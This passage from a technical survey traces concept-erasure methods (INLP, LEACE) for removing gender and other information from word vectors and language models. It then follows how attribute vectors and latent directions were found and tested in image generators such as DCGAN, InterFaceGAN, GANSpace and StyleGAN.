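and before rescaling, the projection deletes only the first term. Bolukbasi and colleagues had measured an average component along g of 0.08, ignoring sign, across 327 occupations. For two typical occupations the deleted term is therefore about 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064, which is too little to change which words are neighbours. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it still sits beside "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

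The two-dimensional example shows the same thing. Let "receptionist" be (1, 0) and "captain" be (−0.96, −0.28). The edit moves "receptionist" to (0.8, −0.6), the same point as "nurse", and "captain" to (−0.8, 0.6). All three words now have a zero component along g, but the sign of the first coordinate still separates the two female-stereotyped words from the male-stereotyped one. Gonen and Goldberg concluded that g measures a word's gender association but doesn't determine it. A program that screens CVs could learn to favour men from the remaining associations alone.

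Their tests may be too strict, though. The most female-biased words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male-biased included "rookie" and "training camp". Removing all information about which group such words came from would also remove much of their meaning, and Bolukbasi and colleagues explicitly wanted to keep the associations among fashion words and among football words. So the classifier partly recovered topic, which correlates with gender in the training text.

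### Removing direction after direction

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), a group that included Gonen and Goldberg, proposed a more thorough method that does not require choosing directions by hand. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict the unwanted property, projects out the direction (or directions) that the classifier uses, and trains a new classifier on what is left. It repeats this until no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common class. The goal is to prevent any linear classifier from recovering the property, which they call linear guarding.

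On another set of word vectors, 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection (INLP) reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-biased and female-biased words from 100% to 49.3%. Ten rounds left an accuracy of 54.4%, whereas removing the differences of ten hand-picked word pairs left 80.7%, so the gain didn't come only from removing more directions. After INLP, clusters of the words no longer matched gender either.

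But a small nonlinear network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, and the correlation between a profession's bias and its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. Ravfogel and colleagues say that the method doesn't protect against nonlinear classifiers and that it depends on training data that resemble the data it is applied to. The protection also holds on average over a whole dataset, so gender might still be recoverable among the biographies of nurses even if it isn't across all biographies.

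They tested INLP on predicting a person's profession from a short biography. With vectors from the language model BERT, INLP roughly halved the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier correctly identified their profession, from 0.184 to 0.095. Accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

### One projection instead of dozens

INLP needs many rounds because the direction a classifier finds generally differs from the direction between the two groups' averages. Projecting it out therefore leaves the averages apart, and the next classifier can use the remaining difference. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reported that projecting out the difference between the averages once hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the other words less.

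*LEACE* proves that linear classifiers fail exactly when the class averages are equal. This explains why, and also what went wrong in 2016. The direction g came from pairs such as she and he, so removing it would not necessarily equalize the averages of female-stereotyped and male-stereotyped occupations.

The LEACE formula is

x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the overall average. W rescales the space so that the data vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part of the result that lies along the difference of the averages, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a property with two values this removes one direction. For 18 parts of speech in BERT it removed 17, whereas 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still hadn't finished the job.

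On the biographies, LEACE cut the gap between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084 and lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when Belrose and colleagues retrained the profession classifier on the edited vectors, the gap rose back to 0.158. The guarantee allows this because it concerns averages over all biographies, while the gap compares men and women within each profession.

A nonlinear classifier can also tell two groups apart when their averages are equal. If one group's values are −1 and 1 and the other group's are all 0, both average 0, but squaring the values separates them perfectly. In an experiment in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), a protected attribute could still be predicted with 84.5% accuracy after LEACE, compared with 88.0% before it and 50% by chance.

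### Whether erasure changes behaviour

Linear erasure is most likely to work at a language model's last layer, because the log-odds between two possible next words are a linear function of that layer's output. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) tested Llama models on prompts about professions. Each profession had a stereotype score (high for "plumber", low for "nurse") and a factual score (high for "waiter", low for "waitress"). In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit increase in the stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.59. After LEACE erased the stereotype score from the last layer, the factor was 0.85, where 1 would mean no effect.

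So the erasure changed behaviour, but it also weakened the model's use of real information. The factor for factual gender fell from 15.71 to 12.14, and in Llama 3 8B from 19.02 to 7.68. Holstege and colleagues' own method also requires the edit to leave the relation to factual gender intact, and it kept that factor at 13.43 in Llama 3 8B. The stereotype factor ended at 0.82, slightly further from 1 than the 0.88 reached with LEACE. The method sometimes fails in middle layers. *Hidden not Deleted* identifies a general drawback of such edits. A linear map can always delete one direction and keep another, but the closer the two are, the more it has to amplify some other inputs.

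Any large edit can damage a model, so a change in behaviour should be compared with the effect of a control edit. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, erased grammatical information from BERT and measured how often it still predicted the right word. The unedited model did so 94.12% of the time. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

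| Erased property | LEACE | Random control | INLP | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 86.82% | 93.71% | 8.74% | 4.67% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 70.96% | 94.01% | 14.60% | 4.86% |
| Broad parts of speech | 90.18% | 93.95% | 72.95% | 90.21% |

The collapse in BERT's performance under INLP is weak evidence that the model depends on grammar, because removing random directions did even more harm in two of the three cases. The smaller drops under LEACE are better evidence, since its controls barely changed performance.

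When information is erased at an earlier layer, later layers can restore it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes an image model in which LEACE removed information about the background at the ninth layer. Linear probes newly trained on that layer did little better than chance, but a nonlinear probe still identified the background almost perfectly, and the accuracy of linear probes recovered within two layers. After the erasure, the activations for the two backgrounds had the same average but still varied in different ways, and the next nonlinear layer turned that into a difference in averages.

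Belrose and colleagues had already tried erasing a property from the input to each layer in turn. When they erased parts of speech this way in the language model LLaMA 7B, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. This effect is large, but parts of speech matter to almost every sentence, so it is weak evidence of whether the method could remove one narrow, unwanted behaviour.

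Removing a direction worked badly in a narrower case, that of texts a small language model, Pythia-70M, had memorized. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that projecting out the direction a probe used to recognize those texts removed most of the signal at the layer where it was applied, but later layers partly rebuilt it. The model still recited the texts, and the average probability of each word or word fragment fell by at most about 11%.

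## 2015–2017: The first attribute vectors in image generators

Word-vector arithmetic ends with a search for the nearest word in a table, but an image generator makes a picture directly from the edited vector, so a bad sum produces a bad picture. By the end of 2015, three groups had still made the arithmetic work for images, and all three cited word2vec as an inspiration.

### Two kinds of generator

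Training a GAN alternates between its two networks. The discriminator, the network that judges images, receives real and generated ones, and training adjusts its weights to increase

log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(z))),

where D(x) is its estimate of the probability that x is real and G(z) is the generator's image for the latent vector z. Training then adjusts the generator's weights to make D(G(z)) larger. Nothing in this procedure requires knowing which z would produce a given photograph, so the finished GAN can't turn a photograph into a latent vector. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested training a separate network for that afterwards.

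A variational autoencoder, or VAE, learns both directions together. In the version that Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, an encoder turns each training image into a mean μ and a spread σ for every latent number. Training draws z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise, and a decoder tries to rebuild the image from z. The quantity to minimize is the reconstruction error plus a penalty,

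½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²),

which is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. The penalty keeps the latent vectors of all images in one region around zero, which is also where random vectors come from when the decoder makes new images. The decoder needs a z for every training image, so a VAE can't do without an encoder. After training, μ serves as the latent vector of any new photograph.

### From hand-picked samples to labelled photographs

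Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, presented DCGAN, a GAN made of convolutional layers that trained more reliably than earlier designs. Its generator turns 100 random numbers into an image of 64 × 64 pixels. They trained one on about 350,000 faces from web photographs. Without an encoder, they had to pick out generated faces that showed what they wanted and use the vectors that had produced them. They then computed

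smiling woman − neutral woman + neutral man,

and the generator drew a smiling man. The same kind of sum done directly on pixels gave a noisy overlap of misaligned faces.

Results were unstable with one sample per concept, so the group averaged the vectors of three. They gave no reason for the instability. One face's vector probably carries its own peculiarities, such as pose and hairstyle, into the sum, as happens with single pairs of words. The sum may also be an unusual input for the generator. If each latent number is drawn evenly from between −1 and 1, adding and subtracting three unrelated vectors gives a vector about √3 ≈ 1.7 times the usual length, with about a third of its numbers outside that range. Averaging three samples per concept shortens each term by a factor of √3, which brings the sum back to the usual length and leaves only about 8% of its numbers outside the range.

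Radford and colleagues also made a "turn" vector from four averaged samples of faces looking left and right. Adding fractions of it to random faces changed their pose. In a separate experiment, they edited a hidden layer to remove windows from generated bedrooms. They drew boxes around 52 windows and fitted a classifier to find which of the layer's feature maps (grids of activations, one per filter) responded to windows, then switched off the 200 maps with positive weights. New bedrooms mostly lacked windows and sometimes had doors or mirrors instead, though image quality fell somewhat. *GANspection* (2019) repeated the smile arithmetic on a newer GAN and again got a smiling man.

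An encoder lets researchers compute attribute vectors from labelled photographs instead of a few hand-picked samples. Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015) combined a VAE with a GAN in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*. A plain VAE compares each image with its reconstruction pixel by pixel, so a face shifted slightly sideways counts as a large error, and its pictures tend to be blurry. The VAE/GAN instead compares the activations that the two images produce in a discriminator, and also trains the decoder to fool that discriminator.

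They trained it on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs labelled for 40 yes-or-no attributes, without using the labels. They then encoded the photographs and, for each attribute, subtracted the average encoding of faces without it from the average encoding of faces with it. Adding the resulting vector for bangs gave each face bangs that matched its own hair in colour and texture. But maleness and moustaches appeared together in the edited faces, as they do in the dataset. Larsen and colleagues warned that the method would also have trouble separating heavy makeup from lipstick.

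Other papers soon used the same method. *Reconstructing Faces from fMRI Patterns using Deep Generative Neural Networks* (2018) computed a smile vector from 1,000 smiling and 1,000 non-smiling faces. Adding the vector made other faces smile, and subtracting it made them frown.

### Training a network to support the arithmetic

Nobody had trained DCGAN or the VAE/GAN to do analogies. Reed, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Visual Analogy-Making*, did so directly. Their network has an encoder f and a decoder g, and each training example consists of four images. Images a and b might show a shape before and after a rotation, c another shape, and d that other shape after the same rotation. Training minimizes the squared pixel error between d and

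g(f(b) − f(a) + f(c)).

Because the right answer is known, they could measure how well addition worked. They also applied the same change several times in a row, and compared addition with a small network that computes each step from both the difference f(b) − f(a) and the current latent vector. The table gives the pixel errors.

| Change | Addition, 1 step | Addition, 4 steps | Computed step, 1 step | Computed step, 4 steps |
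|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 8.39 | 21.5 | 1.98 | 2.87 |
| Scaling | 5.57 | 14.6 | 3.97 | 11.9 |
| Moving sideways or up | 5.44 | 7.45 | 3.84 | 4.61 |

Addition did worst on rotation, and more training would not easily fix this. A shape that turns by 15 degrees 24 times is back where it started, but adding the same vector 24 times moves further and further from the starting point. The decoder would have to learn to map distant points to the same picture. A computed step can change direction as the shape turns, but a fixed vector can't. DCGAN's turn vector avoided the problem because the faces only moved between left and right.

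Adding vectors could also transfer an animation, such as a sword slash, to video-game characters that were not in the network's training data. The average error fell from 56.0 to 23.0 in a version that kept a character's identity and pose in separate parts of the vector and learned identity from labels for features such as hair and armour.

### The smile vector and gender

The smile vector is an attribute vector that Turner and colleagues later called the most famous case of steering an image generator. In *Sampling Generative Networks*, White (2016) computed it as Larsen and colleagues had, by subtracting the mean latent vector of non-smiling faces in CelebA from that of smiling ones. He also set up an online service that automatically added smiles to photographs or removed them. One visible flaw was that removing a smile also made the face look more male.

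The cause was the mix of photographs in CelebA.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 17% | 31% |
| Not smiling | 25% | 27% |

About 53% of the women and 40% of the men smile, so men make up 35% of the smiling faces (17 of 48) and 48% of the non-smiling ones (25 of 52).

Suppose the latent space has only two numbers. The first is 1 for a smiling face and 0 otherwise. The second is 10 for men and 0 for women, since gender affects more of the picture than a smile does. The average smiling face is (1, 3.54) and the average non-smiling face is (0, 4.81), so the smile vector is (1, −1.27). Subtracting it from a smiling woman at (1, 0) gives (0, 1.27), which removes the smile but also moves her face 13% of the way toward the value for men. Subtracting three times the vector would move it 38% of the way.

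White's correction was to repeat photographs from the smaller groups until the two attributes were balanced. Starting from 100 faces in the proportions above, one could repeat photographs until each of the four groups had 31. Men would then make up half of the smiling faces and half of the non-smiling ones. The averages become (1, 5) and (0, 5), and the smile vector becomes (1, 0). In general, if the two properties contribute separately to the latent vector, the unwanted part of the smile vector is

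(share of men among smiling faces − share of men among non-smiling faces) × (average man − average woman).

Balancing makes the first factor zero, however large the second is.

Balancing also works when the correlation is real rather than an accident of sampling. In CelebA, 75% of smiling people have their mouths open, compared with 23% of people who aren't smiling. After balancing, White had separate vectors for smiling and opening the mouth, and could apply them in different amounts.

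Balancing requires a label for the confounding attribute. Some photographs in CelebA are labelled blurry, and White hoped to sharpen his VAE's output by subtracting a blur vector. This reduced the blur but also brightened the faces, apparently because the labellers were more likely to call dark photographs blurry. CelebA has no label for brightness, so he blurred a large set of photographs with a filter and subtracted the mean latent vector of the originals from that of the blurred copies. Brightness cancelled out because both sets contained the same photographs, and subtracting the new vector sharpened the output without brightening the faces.

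Smiling was one of the easier attributes to isolate. *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder* (2016) measured the correlations among 13 attribute vectors from CelebA and found that smiling had almost no correlation with most of the others. The vector for "attractive" correlated strongly with the one for makeup and negatively with those for "male" and grey hair. Balancing the photographs across all 40 yes-or-no attributes isn't feasible, because there are about a trillion possible combinations, far more than there are photographs. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) balanced only smiling and gender when computing its vectors for other attributes.

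### Editing the activations of a classifier

In *Deep Feature Interpolation for Image Content Changes*, Upchurch, Gardner and colleagues (2016) used VGG-19 instead of a generator. VGG-19 is a publicly available network trained only to sort photographs into object categories. Its final layer separates the categories with a linear rule, so the earlier layers must arrange images so that such a rule works. They reasoned that moving in one direction might therefore be enough to change a face from "no beard" to "beard".

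To add a beard to a photograph x, the method records its activations φ(x) at three layers of VGG-19. It then finds the 100 bearded and 100 beardless faces that best match x in their other attributes, and takes the difference v between the two groups' average activations. The target is φ(x) + αv. A classifier only runs from image to label, so the last step is a search for an image y that produces nearly those activations. It adjusts the pixels of y to minimize

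½ |φ(x) + αv − φ(y)|² + λR(y),

where R penalizes abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

This is steering only in a loose sense, because the later layers of VGG-19 never run on the edited activations and the classifier's own behaviour does not change. Unlike ordinary steering, the search also corrects errors, since it returns an image whose activations are close to the target even if no image matches the target exactly.

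Choosing similar faces is another way to deal with unwanted correlations. If the bearded faces were older than the others, v would also age the person. But choosing similar faces means that every photograph gets its own vector. In tests on filling in missing parts of a face, using too few similar faces produced features that didn't fit their surroundings, while using too many could produce a nose with two tips, because the average mixed faces turned left with faces turned right.

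Upchurch and colleagues compared their classifier method with the VAE/GAN of Larsen and colleagues in a blind test. They made six changes to each of 38 photographs of men, and asked 136 online workers which result better showed the new attribute while preserving the person's identity. The workers preferred the classifier method by 12 to 1 overall, ranging from 4.6 to 1 for ageing to 38 to 1 for glasses. This doesn't show that its vectors were better, because the VAE/GAN has to compress a face into a latent vector and redraw it, which can lose the person's identity before anyone adds a vector. By contrast, the classifier method keeps about a million activations for a photograph of 200 × 200 pixels, more numbers than the photograph contains.

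It is more surprising that a network trained only to recognize objects supports such edits. The group suspected that this was because its training photographs were so varied. In early tests, VGG-19 did better on faces than VGG-Face, a similar network trained on faces. The method needs aligned photographs and can't rotate an object or change its shape. Too large a coefficient produces unnatural images, and editing even a small picture takes 20 seconds.

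### Directions without labels

Labels limit the search to properties that somebody thought to record. Goh's essay *Decoding The Thought Vector* (2017) looked for directions without them. He proposed that each latent vector is a sum of a few directions, which he called atoms, from a long list:

z ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …,

with most of the coefficients a equal to zero. The list can contain more atoms than z has numbers, so there are many ways to write the same z, and the method prefers the one that uses the fewest atoms. Suppose the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (1.2, 1.6) could be 1.2 of the first plus 1.6 of the second, but it is also just 2 of the third. An algorithm called k-SVD finds a suitable list of atoms from a large set of latent vectors. This approach is known as sparse coding.

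Goh applied it to a VAE trained on CelebA, with the same design as White's. By looking at how each atom changed a face, he found directions for lighting, facial hair, expression, head angle, and the shape of the face and forehead. Unlike White, he didn't have to decide in advance what to look for.

He also tried it on NeuralTalk2, which turns a photograph into a vector and the vector into a caption. One photograph showed a keyboard with Lego figures, but the caption mentioned only computer equipment. The photograph's vector contained an atom otherwise found in the vectors for photographs of skateboarders, so it held some information about the figures that the caption left out.

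Adding atoms was less predictable for captions than for faces. Combining "statue" with a snowboarding atom gave "a statue of a man riding a horse", and when Goh mixed two unrelated sentences, one often abruptly dominated the caption. An atom that seemed to count up to four turned airplanes into knives, which he couldn't explain. Negative coefficients had worked in the face model but had no clear meaning in the captioning network, apparently because the layer that produces its vectors replaces negative numbers with zero.

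Goh ended by asking why such directions exist. They might come from the network's design or the data, and he didn't know whether sparse coding describes how networks store information or only approximates it. Running k-SVD can't resolve this on its own, because it returns a list of atoms for any set of vectors, and Goh assigned their meanings by looking at examples. Researchers later applied the same approach to language model activations, for example in *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*.

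### Judging by eye

Radford and colleagues, Larsen and colleagues, and White all presented their attribute vectors mainly through pictures of faces before and after the edit. Such pictures are good evidence that an edit can work, but they don't show how often it does. None of the three measured how many randomly chosen faces failed to change, how often an edit altered the person's apparent age or identity, or how large the coefficient could get before faces became badly distorted.

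Larsen and colleagues trained a separate network to recognize attributes in generated faces. They used it only to score generators that received the desired attributes as an extra input, not to score faces edited with attribute vectors.

To compare vectors numerically, White used each one as a linear probe. A face counts as smiling if the dot product of its latent vector with the smile vector is above some threshold. Across the 40 attributes, the average accuracy was 86% for his VAE and 84% for a GAN that came with an encoder. These averages make the vectors look better than they are, because many attributes are rare. The baldness classifiers scored 98%, but always answering "no" would also score well because most people aren't bald.

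Smiling is a fairer test, since about half the faces smile. The VAE's smile vector classified 87% of faces correctly and the GAN's 68%, compared with 52% for always answering "not smiling". But White's pictures of a face gradually starting to smile come from the same GAN. A vector that is poor at recognizing smiles can evidently still produce them, so the classification scores don't reliably show how well the edits worked.

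## 2018–2021: Finding and testing directions in GANs

From 2018, researchers increasingly used other trained networks to label generated images. A classifier can score thousands of faces for age or smiling before and after an edit, and a segmentation network can mark every pixel that belongs to a tree. These labels made it practical to search for directions systematically and to measure their side effects. GANs had also improved, with Progressive GAN generating faces at 1024 × 1024 pixels, compared with DCGAN's 64 × 64.

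### Switching objects off and on

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied Progressive GANs trained on photographs of churches, bedrooms and other scenes. They examined a hidden layer with 512 feature maps, which they called units, to find out which units produced which objects.

They enlarged each unit's activation map to the size of the image and kept the area where activation was high. They then compared this area with the pixels that a segmentation network had labelled as, for example, sofa. The score is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. If the unit covers 300 pixels, the sofa covers 400, and they share 200, the score is 200/500 = 0.4. One unit in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables of many colours, materials and viewpoints. Units that matched objects were common in layers 4 to 7 but almost absent from the first layer. Units in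 the last layers mostly matched edges, colours and materials.

A match might be only a correlation, so the group edited the units and used the remaining layers to generate the image. If a group of units causes an object to appear, setting them to zero should remove it, and setting them to a fixed high value should insert it. The group measured the effect as the amount of the object in the image with the units forced on, minus the amount with them forced off. Because most objects depended on several units, the group searched for the combination with the largest effect.

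Switching off 20 of the 512 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows from generated conference rooms, but tables and chairs only shrank. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms, perhaps because nearly every bedroom in the training photographs has one. Adding objects depended on the surroundings too. Switching on the "door" units in a church wall produced a door that matched the building's style and angle, but the same edit in the sky or on a tree produced nothing. Later layers evidently cancelled the edit, although Bau and colleagues couldn't explain how.

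The same method repaired flawed images. A person could take about ten minutes to pick out 20 units that were active where images had visible defects. Switching those units off lowered the Fréchet inception distance, a measure of the statistical difference between generated and real images, from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. This comparison is good evidence that the chosen units caused the defects. However, the test used images in which those units were especially active, so it doesn't show how much an average image would improve. Bolei Zhou, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on two of the direction-finding methods below and later on Policy Dissection, which edits the units of trained policies.

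### Fitting a boundary in latent space

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, introduced InterFaceGAN, which finds a direction for any attribute a classifier can recognize. They generated faces from 500,000 random latent vectors and used a classifier to score each face for pose, smiling, age, gender and eyeglasses. For each attribute, they kept the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces, because the classifier was less reliable on those in between. They then fitted a linear boundary between the two groups using 70% of their latent vectors.

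The direction n is the vector of length 1 at right angles to this boundary, and the edit is

z′ = z + αn.

Depending on the attribute, the boundaries correctly classified 95.6% to 100% of the held-out extreme faces and 75.3% to 90.3% of the 480,000 faces left out of the selection.

This n is the direction of a linear probe, which can point in a different direction from a difference vector. Here the two directions should be nearly the same, because Progressive GAN draws its latent numbers independently from the same bell curve. If an attribute depends only on the component of z along n, the average latent vectors on the two sides of the boundary differ only along n.

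The bell curve also limits how far an edit can sensibly go, because a random latent vector has less than a one-in-a-million chance of lying more than 5 units from a given boundary. Faces that Shen and colleagues moved beyond that distance no longer looked like the same person. Smaller edits along the pose direction turned heads gradually, even though the labels recorded only left or right, and produced profile views that were scarce in the training photographs. A direction fitted to 4,000 faces with visible flaws could repair some of them.

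### Projecting out a second attribute

The directions for older age, male gender and wearing eyeglasses pointed partly the same way. Their cosine similarities were 0.49 between age and gender, 0.38 between age and eyeglasses, and 0.52 between gender and eyeglasses. These are close to the correlations among the classifier's scores for the generated faces (0.42, 0.35 and 0.47), as expected if each score depends on the position along its direction.

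*InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of the paper, measured the side effects by moving 2,000 faces along each direction and scoring them again with a classifier. The table gives the average changes in score.

| Direction | Age score | Gender score | Eyeglasses score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | +0.50 | +0.35 | +0.08 |
| Male | +0.20 | +0.59 | +0.08 |
| Eyeglasses | +0.19 | +0.37 | +0.24 |

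Moving toward eyeglasses changed the gender score more than the eyeglasses score. The side effects were also asymmetric, as adding glasses aged the faces more than ageing the faces added glasses. The cosine between two directions is the same whichever one is applied, so it can't fully predict side effects.

White had dealt with such correlations by balancing the photographs before computing a vector. InterFaceGAN instead corrects the finished direction by subtracting its projection onto the second one. For age and gender this gives

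n_age − 0.49 n_gender.

For example, suppose the gender direction is (1, 0) and the age direction is (0.49, 0.87). Two steps along the age direction move a face by (0.98, 1.74), which includes 0.98 toward male. The corrected direction is (0, 0.87), so two steps along it move the face by (0, 1.74) and leave gender unchanged. The correction also weakens the effect on age, because the face moves 1.74 × 0.87 ≈ 1.5 units along the original age direction instead of 2.

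With two attributes to protect, subtracting the projections separately would overcorrect, because age and gender overlap and their shared part would go twice. For eyeglasses, the right direction is n_glasses − x n_age − y n_gender, where x and y make its products with the age and gender directions zero:

0.38 − x − 0.49y = 0 and 0.52 − 0.49x − y = 0.

The solution is x ≈ 0.16 and y ≈ 0.44, which leaves a vector of length 0.84. In the group's pictures, this direction added glasses and largely preserved age and gender, though in one picture the hair blended into the background.

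### StyleGAN's intermediate latent space

Projection reduces the entanglement in the input noise. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, argued that this noise can't be completely free of entanglement, and designed StyleGAN to avoid the problem.

Suppose the training photographs show women with long or short hair, but men only with short hair. If one latent number controlled gender and another controlled hair length, random noise would regularly produce long-haired men, and the discriminator would reject them. The noise follows a bell curve, which has no gap where that combination could be left out, so training has to bend the mapping from noise to images until the other three combinations fill the whole space. A straight step in one attribute then tends to change the other.

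StyleGAN first passes the noise z through eight layers that turn it into another vector, w, also with 512 numbers. These vectors don't have to follow a bell curve, so their space, called W, can leave the region for long-haired men nearly empty and keep gender and hair length on separate straight axes. Training isn't guaranteed to produce this arrangement, but Karras and colleagues expected it to, because generating realistic images should be easier when the attributes are separate.

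The original StyleGAN uses w to compute a "style" for each layer, which consists of two numbers for every feature map. The layer rescales each map to an average of 0 and a spread of 1, then multiplies it by the first number and adds the second. The next layer rescales its maps again, so each style mainly affects one layer. Karras and colleagues also trained the generator on pairs of vectors, with one controlling the early layers and the other the later ones. Copying the early styles from one face to another transferred pose, face shape and glasses, while copying the late styles mainly transferred colours.

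When Shen and colleagues repeated their experiment in W, the directions were almost at right angles, and large edits caused fewer unwanted changes than in the noise space. The age direction raised the age score by 0.54 and the gender score by only 0.03, but it also raised the eyeglasses score by 0.20. Although the age and eyeglasses directions both added glasses, they were already nearly at right angles, so projection couldn't fix this. StyleGAN had apparently learned a way of making people older that included glasses, separate from the direction that adds glasses alone.

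### Ranking directions without a classifier

InterFaceGAN finds only attributes that somebody has trained a classifier to recognize. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) used principal component analysis (PCA) instead. PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. PCA would be useless on the input noise, because the noise varies equally in every direction.

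For StyleGAN, GANSpace drew many random z, computed w for each, and applied PCA to the w vectors. Adding a multiple of a component to w edits the image. BigGAN, a generator trained on 1,000 categories of photograph, has no space like W, so GANSpace applied PCA to the activations of BigGAN's first linear layer. It then used linear regression to find the direction in z that best matched each component.

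The components are unlabeled, so a person has to look at the edited images to decide what each one does. In a StyleGAN2 model of faces, the first component mostly changed apparent gender, and the second changed both gender and head rotation. Applying the second only to the first three layers rotated the head with less change in gender. The first 20 components contained all the large changes in layout and viewpoint, and the first 100 were enough to describe a picture's overall appearance.

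Some side effects reflected patterns in the training photographs. Making a car sportier tended to put it on an open road, and turning a dog's head often opened its mouth. The wrinkle edit aged adults but not children, and the lipstick edit had little effect on male faces. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan later confirmed in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization* (2023) that GANSpace edits can be highly entangled. They got cleaner edits from independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose values vary independently of each other.

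*Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (Shen and Zhou, 2020) introduced SeFa, a method that finds directions using only the weights that first act on the latent vector, without any sample images. If the first layer computes y = Az + b, then moving z by αn changes y by αAn for any z. SeFa looks for the directions n of length 1 that make |An| largest. These are the eigenvectors of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalues, and computing them takes less than a second.

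For example, let A have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). A step of length 1 along (0.71, 0.71) moves y by 3, while a step of the same length along (0.71, −0.71) moves it by 1, so SeFa would rank the first direction higher. For StyleGAN, Shen and Zhou formed one large A by stacking the matrices that turn w into the styles of the chosen layers.

On StyleGAN faces, users judged that SeFa changed the intended attribute more adequately than GANSpace in 59% of cases. On Progressive GAN, SeFa controlled pose about as well as InterFaceGAN, and it found directions for hairstyles that a yes-or-no classifier couldn't describe. But it found no separate direction for eyeglasses. The closest direction raised the eyeglasses score by 0.09, the age score by 0.46 and the gender score by 0.55. A method that ranks directions by the size of their effect can easily miss properties that change only a small part of the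 image, such as glasses. SeFa also measures only the change in the first layer, which later layers may amplify or suppress.

### Single channels in StyleSpace

Each number in w affects the styles of every layer, so Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, edited the styles themselves. StyleGAN2, a later version of StyleGAN, has one style number for each feature map, or channel. For images of 1024 × 1024 pixels, it has 9,088 style numbers, of which 3,040 affect only the conversion to colours. The paper calls the space of all these numbers StyleSpace.

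To compare the spaces, they generated 500,000 faces and used classifiers to score them for attributes such as grey hair and lipstick. They then trained models to predict the attributes from the numbers in each space. Disentanglement is high if each number helps predict at most one attribute, and completeness is high if each attribute depends on at most one number.

| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness |
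|---|---|---|
| Input noise (Z) | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Intermediate space (W) | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| StyleSpace | 0.75 | 0.87 |

These scores describe individual coordinates rather than directions, so a space whose attributes lie along separate diagonal directions would score badly but could still be easy to steer. The scores explain why changing one coordinate in StyleSpace often works when changing one in W doesn't.

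To find the channel for an attribute, Wu and colleagues took example faces with that attribute and measured how far each channel's average in them was from its overall average, in units of the channel's normal spread. They then divided this difference by how much it varied among the examples. If one channel is 3 units above average in grey-haired faces, with a spread of 0.5, and another is 1 unit above, with a spread of 2, their scores are 6 and 0.5, so the first is the better candidate. Between 10 and 30 examples were usually enough, whereas InterFaceGAN used 20,000.

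They found a channel for 16 of 26 attributes, but none for the other ten, such as "young" and "chubby", which combine several visible changes.

The StyleSpace paper also compared its method with InterFaceGAN and GANSpace on gender, grey hair and lipstick. It adjusted the coefficients so that all three methods changed the classifier's score for the target attribute equally, then measured the changes in other attributes. StyleSpace had the smallest side effects at every strength tested. This is fairer than using equal coefficients, because a method could then have smaller side effects just by making weaker edits. But all three attributes had their own channel, so the result is little evidence about attributes without one, such as "young".

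Editing a real photograph requires first finding latent numbers that reproduce it. Searching in StyleSpace reproduced photographs more accurately than searching in W, because StyleSpace has many more numbers to adjust, but edits to the results looked less natural. With enough numbers to adjust, the search can reach combinations that the generator never received in training.

### How far a direction reaches

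Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, measured how far edits could go before they stopped working. They chose changes that ordinary software can make: zooming, shifting, rotating and recolouring. This gave them a target for every edit, so they could learn the vector w (here a direction, not StyleGAN's latent vector) by minimizing the average of

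|G(z + αw) − edit(G(z), α)|²,

where edit(G(z), α) is the generated image after the software has, for example, enlarged it by an amount set by α. For shifts and zooms, the error covered only the part of the picture that the software could supply, and the generator filled in the rest. When a daisy moved down, sky appeared above it, and when it moved up, grass appeared below.

Each change, such as a shift or zoom, had one learned vector shared by all 1,000 categories of BigGAN. The shift vectors could move the typical position of an object's centre from the middle of the image to anywhere between 30% and 70% of its width or height. Vertical shifts beyond 150 pixels gave unrealistic pictures. Zooming had less and less effect as the coefficient grew, and image quality fell beyond a factor of eight in either direction.

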